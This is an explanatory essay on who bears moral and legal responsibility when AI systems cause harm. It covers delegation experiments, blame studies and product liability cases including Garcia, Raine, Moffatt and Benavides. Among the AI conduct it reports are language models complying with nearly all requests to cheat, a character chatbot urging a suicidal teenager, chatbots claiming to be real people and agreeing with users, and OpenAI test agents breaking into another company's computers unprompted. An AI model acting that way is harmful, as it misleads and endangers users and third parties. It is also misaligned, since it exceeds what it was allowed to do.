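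Earlier research is just as mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than the humans, and a study of farming in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because the occupants should have foreseen that someone might get hurt. This is close to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. The paper also describes a study in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was autonomous than when a human was driving.

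People may assign credit differently from blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people gave active AI assistants more credit than blame, while still seeing them very much as tools. If that pattern holds, a nurse working with a good fall detector could get less praise for a quick rescue but still take most of the blame for a slow one.

Any of these patterns may change. Awad and colleagues collected their data between 2016 and 2019, when very few people had ridden in a driverless car. If perceived autonomy does matter, people will presumably hold the human teammate less responsible as AI systems take more initiative. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect they found reverses when an AI has broad authority to decide.

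### Rolling dice through a machine

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology instead of the people who make or use it. People can also outsource in advance by giving a machine a job they would feel bad about doing themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple game.

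Köbis and colleagues ran an experiment in which players saw ten die rolls, reported each number and earned that many cents. Players could lie about what they saw. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and a player who reported only sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

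| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose what it should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports: accurate, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

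In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty varied with the type of instruction in almost the same way.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Anyone who writes the rule "if I roll a one, report a six" has spelled out a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and avoid thinking about them. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat* that people have a moral compass but that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. This explanation is incomplete, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to write out the rules, which the researchers had not expected.

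The 15% figure also needs careful reading because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who chose at random would be honest about 14% of the time. Someone who stopped one step short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, but may have seen that as a reasonable compromise. The main results still held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. So the dial probably does encourage cheating, but the figure doesn't show that 85% of people set out to cheat.

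### Agents that refuse

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from the AI than from the human. This is much less cheating than with the dial, which suggests that the type of instruction matters more than whether it goes to a machine or a person.

The models complied with instructions to cheat far more often than people did. Another 975 people acted as human agents, and about half of those instructed to cheat fully refused to do so, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

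Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's own message. A developer would struggle to write such a specific warning for every possible task.

The researchers repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. An agent could declare less on their behalf. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, still more than the human agents did. This time, participants also asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

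These models are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. The dial results don't have this problem, because the dial's program only adjusted the reported numbers until they reached the total for the participant's setting. The small stakes are a more serious limitation. The most anyone could gain by lying about the dice was 25 cents, and the money came from the researchers. People might be more careful with a large fraud, or more tempted by it. Köbis and colleagues note, though, that other researchers have linked cheating in the dice game to real behaviour such as dodging fares.

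A human agent who refuses also protects people who never learn that they were at risk. Suppose the care home's manager wanted a nurse to record night rounds that never happened. The manager might be too embarrassed to ask, and the nurse might refuse. A program that fills in the records would remove both obstacles unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

### Ten dollars and a payment code

In a dictator game, one player, the allocator, receives some money and decides how much to give to another, the recipient, who has no say. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave each allocator $10 and the option of involving ChatGPT, which would then carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code they needed to receive the payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, which gave allocators a practical reason not to do it.

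About 35% of allocators involved the AI anyway, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving the AI made people feel less responsible, so keeping more money bothered them less. To check this, they ran another version in which an ordinary computer program did the same job. The program was also an intermediary between the two players, so any difference between the versions should come from how people saw the AI.

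Allocators chose whether to involve the AI, but those who did so do not seem to have been more selfish to begin with. On a separate measure of how much participants cared about others, the more generous types were more likely to involve the AI, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money. Allocators who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. They may have sincerely believed this, or they may have found it convenient to believe because they wanted to keep $8.

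No responsibility had passed to ChatGPT, whatever the allocators believed. They still decided how to split the money, and on Porter's view a person who delegates a task remains responsible for the result. It is less clear that the allocators did anything wrong. Nobody owes a stranger half of $10 that a researcher has just given them, so the experiment is better evidence about guilt than about broken duties.

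Delegating to artificial agents can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in an experimental game where group members must together give up enough money to avoid a shared loss. Giving money in this game also helps protect the giver, while an allocator in a dictator game gains nothing by giving. A program may also help people stick to a sensible plan when they are tempted to leave the paying to others.

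The same paper describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber that used human agents in a modified dictator game. Participants tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. People could therefore already get others to be selfish for them without AI. AI mainly changes the supply of such agents, since anyone with a phone can now use one that costs almost nothing and seldom objects.

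### Vague instructions

Together, these experiments suggest a problem with vague instructions. People cheat more when they can set a goal and leave the method to a machine, and observers blame them less for what the machine does. Blame for Henry fell from 87 to 50 when he asked for money without mentioning the bank. His request was innocent, so observers might be harder on someone who turned a dial to "maximize profit". But observers often see only the harm and the machine, and never learn how the dial was set.

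Suppose the care home's fall detector had a dial running from "catch every fall" to "fewer interruptions". A manager who would never tell the nurses to ignore one fall in twenty might turn the dial slightly toward "fewer interruptions" after they complained about false alarms. If a resident then fell and lay on the floor all night, the family would probably hear that the sensor had missed the fall.

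Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions. The fall detector's developer could label each setting with the number of falls it expects the system to miss. The manager might still choose fewer interruptions, and might even be right to, but would know how many falls the system was expected to miss as a result.

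## How product liability law assigns responsibility

A label giving the expected number of missed falls would also matter if the resident's family went to court. The developer could argue that the label was a fair warning, but the family could use it as proof that the developer knew some residents would fall and not be found. Suppose the home is in the United States, where judges in each state have made much of the law on injuries. They often follow the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of senior lawyers.

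### Suing with and without proof of fault

In a negligence claim, the family would have to prove that the defendant owed the resident a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The home clearly owed the duty. It is less certain that the home was careless, because detectors had done well in other homes and many sensible managers would have ended the rounds. The developer may also have owed a duty, even though it never met the resident. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that, under Florida law, people who create a foreseeable risk to others owe them a duty if they can control the risk.

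Under strict liability, the family would not have to show that anyone was careless. A business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the business took every possible care. Florida's Supreme Court adopted this rule from section 402A of the second Restatement in 1976, and in the same case extended it to foreseeable bystanders. This helps the resident, who never bought the detector.

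Strict liability restores some of the protection that the resident lost when a sensor replaced a person, because a sensor can be defective even though it cannot be negligent. However, the rule applies to businesses that sell products, and the home sells care, which is a service. Most courts likewise do not hold a hospital strictly liable for a faulty implant that its surgeons used. The family could therefore sue the developer without proving fault, but would have to prove fault to hold the home liable. This is hard to reconcile with Porter's view that responsibility follows the decision to delegate, since the home made that decision.

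### What counts as a defect

A seller has to pay for an injury its product causes only if the product has a defect. A detector with a cracked lens has a manufacturing defect, because that unit differs from what the developer intended. A design defect is in the plan, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk when a reasonable warning would have reduced it.

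The law is strictest about manufacturing defects. The developer would have to pay for harm from the cracked lens however carefully the factory inspected its work. But the detector that missed the fall had no such flaw, and every other copy would have missed it too, so the family would have to claim a design defect. They might argue instead that the developer intended the model to catch every fall, so a model that misses some is defective in the same way as a cracked lens. If courts accepted this, every mistake by a learned system would be a manufacturing defect. Courts probably won't accept it, because developers know before they sell a model that it will make some mistakes.

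In design cases, courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people would expect a fall detector to notice someone who lies beneath it until breakfast, so the test seems to favour the family. The developer could reply that its label told buyers to expect some misses, or that ordinary people don't know how well such a system should perform. California's Supreme Court limits the test to products that people can judge from everyday experience.

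Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with another design the maker could have used. The third Restatement, from 1998, generally requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative. Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectation test. California allows either test. Under its risk-utility test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. That would help the family a good deal, because the developer has the training recordings and test results.

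The risk-utility test is hard to apply to a learned system, because a change that fixes one mistake may cause others. Suppose the detector misses 200 of 10,000 recorded falls. The family's expert retrains it with recordings of unusual walking frames, and the new version catches 20 of those 200, including this resident's. But it misses 30 falls that the old version caught, bringing the total missed to 210. Under the third Restatement, an alternative that introduces equal or greater dangers does not show that the original was defective.

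The family would do better to criticise the conventional engineering around the model. For example, the developer could have added a rule that rings the nurse's phone if a resident leaves bed at night and does not return within twenty minutes. An expert can estimate how many falls the rule would detect and how many false alarms it would cause, without having to explain why the model classed the scene as ordinary.

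The missed fall is weak evidence that the detector was defective, because even a sound detector misses some falls. By contrast, if a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, a jury may infer that they were defective without knowing which part broke, because sound brakes do not fail that soon.

A warning claim avoids these difficulties, but if the developer's list of untested equipment left out this walking frame, the family would still have to show that including it would have made a difference. The Florida court noted in *Garcia* that people who did not read a product's label cannot win a claim based on what it left out. The same reasoning would probably apply if the manager never opened the list, so the manager's carelessness could protect the developer.

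### Causes and shares

The fall broke the resident's hip, and it would have happened even with a nurse in the corridor. The home or the developer would therefore owe compensation only for the harm added by the delay in getting help, such as a night of pain and a slower recovery. The family would also have to show that the nurse would have come promptly after an alert.

More than one party may have contributed to the delay. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each a percentage of the responsibility, as a Florida jury did with a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Suppose the jury values the harm from the delay at $100,000 and assigns 60% to the home and 40% to the developer. In Florida, each would generally pay only its own share, so if the home had gone bankrupt, the family would get only the developer's $40,000. Some other states would let the family collect the full amount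 from the developer. A jury may also assign a share to the injured person, perhaps for ignoring a call button within reach, and reduce the award accordingly, but it cannot assign a share to the detector.

These percentages divide responsibility in a way that Kiener thought impossible in morality, where each person may be answerable for the whole harm. They determine how much each party pays, but a developer that pays 40% of the damages may still owe the family a full explanation.

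### Dangerous activities

A separate rule for abnormally dangerous activities imposes liability without fault or a defect. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if the dynamite was sound and the crew did everything right. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

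Watching for falls with a sensor does not qualify as a dangerous activity, because the risk comes from falling and the sensor on the whole reduces the harm. The case for including AI agents that act by themselves is stronger. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties. Under negligence, victims bear any harm that remains after everyone has been careful, whereas the rule for dangerous activities makes whoever runs the agents liable for it.

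Much would depend on how a court described the activity. Using a chatbot is very common, but only a few companies test thousands of powerful agents at once. A court could call that testing uncommon even though millions of people use the finished product.

### A boy and a chatbot

*Garcia* is the best-known American ruling on whether product liability covers conversational AI. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her son Sewell Setzer downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app thought social media was the problem.

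In February 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to her right now. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered much evidence. At that stage, a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether the law would then offer a remedy. On 21 May 2025, the court dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally caused her emotional distress, but let all her other claims go forward, including strict liability and negligence. It did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death.

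Character Technologies had argued that it owed the boy no duty, because it never had custody of him as a hospital has of a patient. The court agreed that controlling an app is not the same as having custody of its user. But it held that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, which was enough for a duty of care.

### The app and the ideas in it

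The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service, so product liability could not apply. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One court refused when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and another refused when a family blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver.

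Garcia complained about what the characters had told her son and about how the company had built the app. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and often insisted they were real people. The court held that the app is a product so far as her claims concern defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it. It reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

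The law professor Eric Goldman criticises this distinction in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is a form of expression. He would prefer a simple rule that intangible things are never products.

Goldman has a good point about the stuttering, which is part of the text the chatbot produces. Training shaped both the "Uhm" and the chatbot's last message to the boy, so it is hard to call one design and the other an idea. The distinction between design and ideas works better for age checks, because a company can check ages without changing anything the characters tell adults. Goldman's own rule would also have odd results. The care home's detector is tangible because it comes with a sensor. If the developer had sold the same model as software for cameras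 the home already owned, the resident would have spent just as long on the floor but would have had no strict liability claim.

Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check users' ages, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from requiring such checks online. About five weeks after the *Garcia* order, the US Supreme Court weakened this argument by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. That ruling concerned sexual material, so it does not settle what a state may require of chatbots in general.

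### Whose speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They relied on their users' right to receive speech, and the court agreed that a company may raise its customers' rights as a defense. But at that stage the court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. It cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the choice to an AI system. An algorithm that a person writes to delete posts with a certain message carries out that person's decision, but if a language model decides which posts are hateful, it is less clear that any person has decided.

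Goldman finds this baffling, because he thinks words strung together are obviously speech and the only real question is who is speaking. He points out that the defendants avoided that question by relying on listeners' rights. Calling the chatbot's words their own would have strengthened their free-speech defence, but might have made them easier to sue for defamation.

Barrett's doubt resembles the philosophical argument for a responsibility gap. In both, a machine comes between a person's decision and the result, making it uncertain whether the result is still the person's doing. If Matthias is right, the machine's independence excuses its makers, but in *Garcia* it counted against the company because it cast doubt on whether the company could claim the protection that human speakers have.

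### Google as a supplier

Garcia also sued Google. The founders of Character Technologies had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, and according to the complaint, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started the company. Google later supplied the company with computing power. In 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

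Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, however, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and doing so made the product defective. The court held that publishing technology that others imitate would not be enough. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and provided computing services the app could not exist without, and the court let the claim proceed.

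The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. To show that knowledge, Garcia relied on internal Google research about the dangers of its models. Goldman notes that Google had no chance at that stage to show what anyone had done about those dangers after 2021.

Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build. That reading seems too broad, given the close involvement that Garcia alleged. Suppose the fall detector's developer had started from a general image model that anyone can download. The model's maker would have had no part in adapting it for use in bedrooms, so the family would have to prove that the model itself was defective. If the maker's engineers had spent six months adapting it to recognise falls, the maker's role would be much closer to the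 one Garcia's complaint attributes to Google.

### Settlement without an appeal

*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that on 15 July 2025 the trial court refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling immediately. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle. JURIST, in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, reports that the companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. No appeal court has therefore decided whether the ruling was right, and other judges are free to disagree with it. The ruling still has influence, and Chambers, in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), treats it as a sign that courts are extending to AI an approach they first used for social media, which looks at what a system does and how its maker designed it.

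JURIST also quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who objects that strict liability promises compensation for visible harm but may discourage systems whose unseen benefits outweigh their harms. For example, the residents whom a detector helped within three minutes do not appear in court. This is a strong objection to making a developer pay for every missed fall, but a weaker one to liability for a defective design, since under the risk-utility test a court should count the people a design helps.

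### The suits against OpenAI

The next important rulings may come from California. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they bring claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims could still survive. In 2023, a California judge ruled in a group of suits over social media that the platforms were not products but that users could sue for negligence.

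Part of the Raines' case resembles the twenty-minute rule for the fall detector. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). This is evidence of an alternative design that OpenAI could have used without retraining the model.

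OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case as Safety Research Lead*, from the news aggregator Particle, its answer to the lawsuit cited more than 100 messages in which ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis help. OpenAI also cited misuse, his existing risk factors, and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Section 230 looks like the weakest of these defences, because ChatGPT wrote the messages itself. Causation is harder for the parents to overcome, because a jury would have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. A teenager's earlier troubles make that difficult to prove, even with a complete record of the conversations. Misuse is a limited defence, since manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI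 could foresee that unhappy teenagers would use ChatGPT.

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought *Raine* together with eleven other suits. The judge paused all twelve, including any argument over whether the claims were legally sound, until a single judge could take charge. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that month, in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), that courts had yet to decide duty, defect and causation in *Raine*. In October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* on four more private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the group. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week, mainly for claiming that its products were safe.

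Lawyers in seven of the suits listed features of ChatGPT that they consider defects, including its memory for intimate details, its show of empathy, its tendency to agree with users and its constant availability. A risk-utility test would give very different results for these features. OpenAI can switch off the memory, so an expert could compare ChatGPT with and without it. The tendency to agree comes from training, and reducing it might change thousands of other answers. Someone in distress at four in the morning may be glad of the constant availability.

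Feldman, a scholar quoted in the legal newspaper Daily Journal on a suit over ChatGPT's legal advice, thinks the central question is whether AI models are more like libraries or advisers. Feldman expects courts to consider how a fix would affect the product and whether general warnings that AI makes mistakes are enough. Such a warning would probably do little for a boy who believes that a chatbot character loves him.

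### Warning strangers

Some of the people suing OpenAI never used ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions about her before he killed her. Under the rule for bystanders, a victim does not need to have used the product, but courts seldom require anyone to protect one person from a crime by another.

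In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of them, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. PBS reports that she alleges the accused man, a student who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when it was busiest near the student union. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

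The nearest precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist hears and understands the threat, but millions of people talk to ChatGPT without anyone at OpenAI reading what they write, and a question about when a building is busy is usually innocent. OpenAI's argument is fairly strong if Joshi has to show that the company knew about this particular man.

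This argument is weaker against a claim about design. OpenAI could have known that a few of its users would plan violence, though it could not have known what one student was planning, just as the care home's manager could have known that the detector would miss some falls. The law can require a general precaution against a risk that is foreseeable only in general terms. The court in *Garcia* used similar reasoning when it found that releasing a risky app created a duty, although the judge in Joshi's case does not have to follow it.

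The precaution would also have drawbacks. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. If an automatic alarm had wrongly reported only one user in 100,000 each week, police would have received reports on more than 7,000 innocent people a week. Having employees check each report first would reduce that number, but strangers would then be reading private conversations. Once an employee has read a threat, the company can no longer claim that it did not know about it. The law firm Edelson (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, describes suits over another shooting in which the company allegedly did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police in that case, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

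### Answering for what the machine tells people

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. When Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

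In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's defence and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal did not need to find a defect in the chatbot or identify the engineer who caused the mistake, but it did find Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held responsible for what its system tells a customer.

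In June 2026, a court in Munich applied a similar idea to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. According to Schneier, the court rejected these defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Ordinary search results mostly point to other people's words, but an overview is new text written by Google's own system.

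Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, and it would be strange if replacing the writers with a machine removed that liability. Schneier estimates that if a tenth of Google's search summaries contain a mistake, Google publishes 16,000 faulty ones every second. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary. Most of the mistakes are harmless, but a publisher that makes them on anything like this scale can hardly present them as rare accidents.

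The rule suits false statements because the company chose to speak to the public through the machine, and the victim relied on the statement or was harmed by it. It would help less in the case of the resident on the floor, because the fall detector sent no message to anyone, and the family would still have to prove a defect or a lack of care. If the care home had installed a chatbot for relatives, and a daughter had received a message from it at midnight that her mother was safely in bed, the home would have been liable for that statement.

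## Two disputed cases: a Tesla crash and OpenAI's runaway agents

Air Canada could not pass responsibility to its chatbot, but the maker of a machine can often blame a person who used it badly. Tesla blamed the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a Miami jury divided responsibility for a death between the distracted driver and Tesla. OpenAI has no careless user to blame in the suit that California brought against it in November 2026, because OpenAI itself was running the test in which its agents broke into another company's computers without being told to.

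### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beside the road. According to a court order in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

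McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's estate, who also sued Tesla. They argued that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs thought the car should have had: a location check to stop Autopilot from working on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

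Tesla's marketing was also part of the dispute. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes a video that told viewers "The car is driving itself", and notes that the footage later turned out to be staged. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* adds that McGee thought he could attend to his phone because he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash like this one. He was careless to rely on the system like that, but Tesla had given people reasons to rely on it.

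### A third of the damages

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. Insurance Journal reports that $19.5 million of this was for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share, about $86 million, from Tesla, however little McGee had paid them in the settlement.

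The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total Tesla has to pay to $242.6 million. Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant and deter others, not to compensate anyone, so more than four-fifths of the total is punishment. Tesla could owe compensation without deserving blame, but the punitive award makes sense only if the jury thought Tesla had behaved very badly.

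This was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The jury judged one crash and didn't count those the system may have prevented, so the verdict doesn't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. It also doesn't settle whether juries are too lenient with carmakers, as Awad and colleagues feared after their experiments. The jury assigned McGee most of the responsibility, but he had his foot on the accelerator, so he was doing more than supervising a machine.

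### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry in July.

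Tesla argues that McGee alone was to blame. It told Bloom that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, answers that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla put it on the roads before it was safe.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product, and the Chamber says the three missing features were not standard at the time. It adds that buyers knew they had to stay alert and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. A car that brakes for things outside its lane would also brake for dangers that do not exist, and the car behind might run into it.

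The point about braking is good, for the same reason that retraining a fall detector to catch one resident may make it miss another. But the limit on where Autopilot works is harder to dismiss, because drivers would have lost only some convenience. On a road where Autopilot refused to switch on, McGee might still have reached for his phone, but he could not have thought the car was watching the road for him.

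Other carmakers had no such limit, which is evidence, but not proof, that Tesla acted reasonably. In a 1932 case about tugs without working radios to pick up storm warnings, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The Chamber also thinks it absurd to require a warning that distracted driving can kill. Everyone knows that looking away from the road is dangerous in an ordinary car, but how obvious the danger is in a car with Autopilot depends on what the driver thinks Autopilot can do, so Tesla's marketing is relevant here too.

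The Chamber also argues that the jury punished Tesla for including one safety technology without including several more, and that other manufacturers will respond by including none. This objection is weaker because Autopilot does more than make cars safer. It also takes over work that would otherwise keep the driver's eyes on the road. This gives a company that sells it a reason, which the maker of an ordinary car lacks, to check where the driver is looking.

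### Punishing the party with the smaller share

Two parties can both be reckless, even when one is more responsible for the harm. If two men race their cars through a town and one hits a child, a jury might give him two-thirds of the responsibility, and nobody would conclude that the other had driven acceptably. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible, but his 67% share of the fault for the crash doesn't measure how badly Tesla behaved.

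The foundation's other argument, that Tesla met industry standards and worked to reduce the risks, is better. Reckless disregard for life is harder to show when a company did what its competitors did, unless it knew about something they didn't or made public claims they would not have made.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. The word "net" matters because the punitive damages are about 4.7 times the $42.6 million that Tesla owes in compensation, but only about 1.6 times the $129 million at which the jury valued the whole harm. A limit of three times the smaller figure would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

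Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge also sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after the crash. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Withholding data is a separate issue from whether Autopilot was defective. Like Duff's driver who walks off after damaging a parked car, a company that withholds the record of a fatal crash deserves criticism whoever caused the crash.

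### The safety driver in Tempe

After an earlier crash in Tempe, Arizona, the driver was the only person a court punished. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. She was looking down just before the impact, and the police concluded she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

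The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

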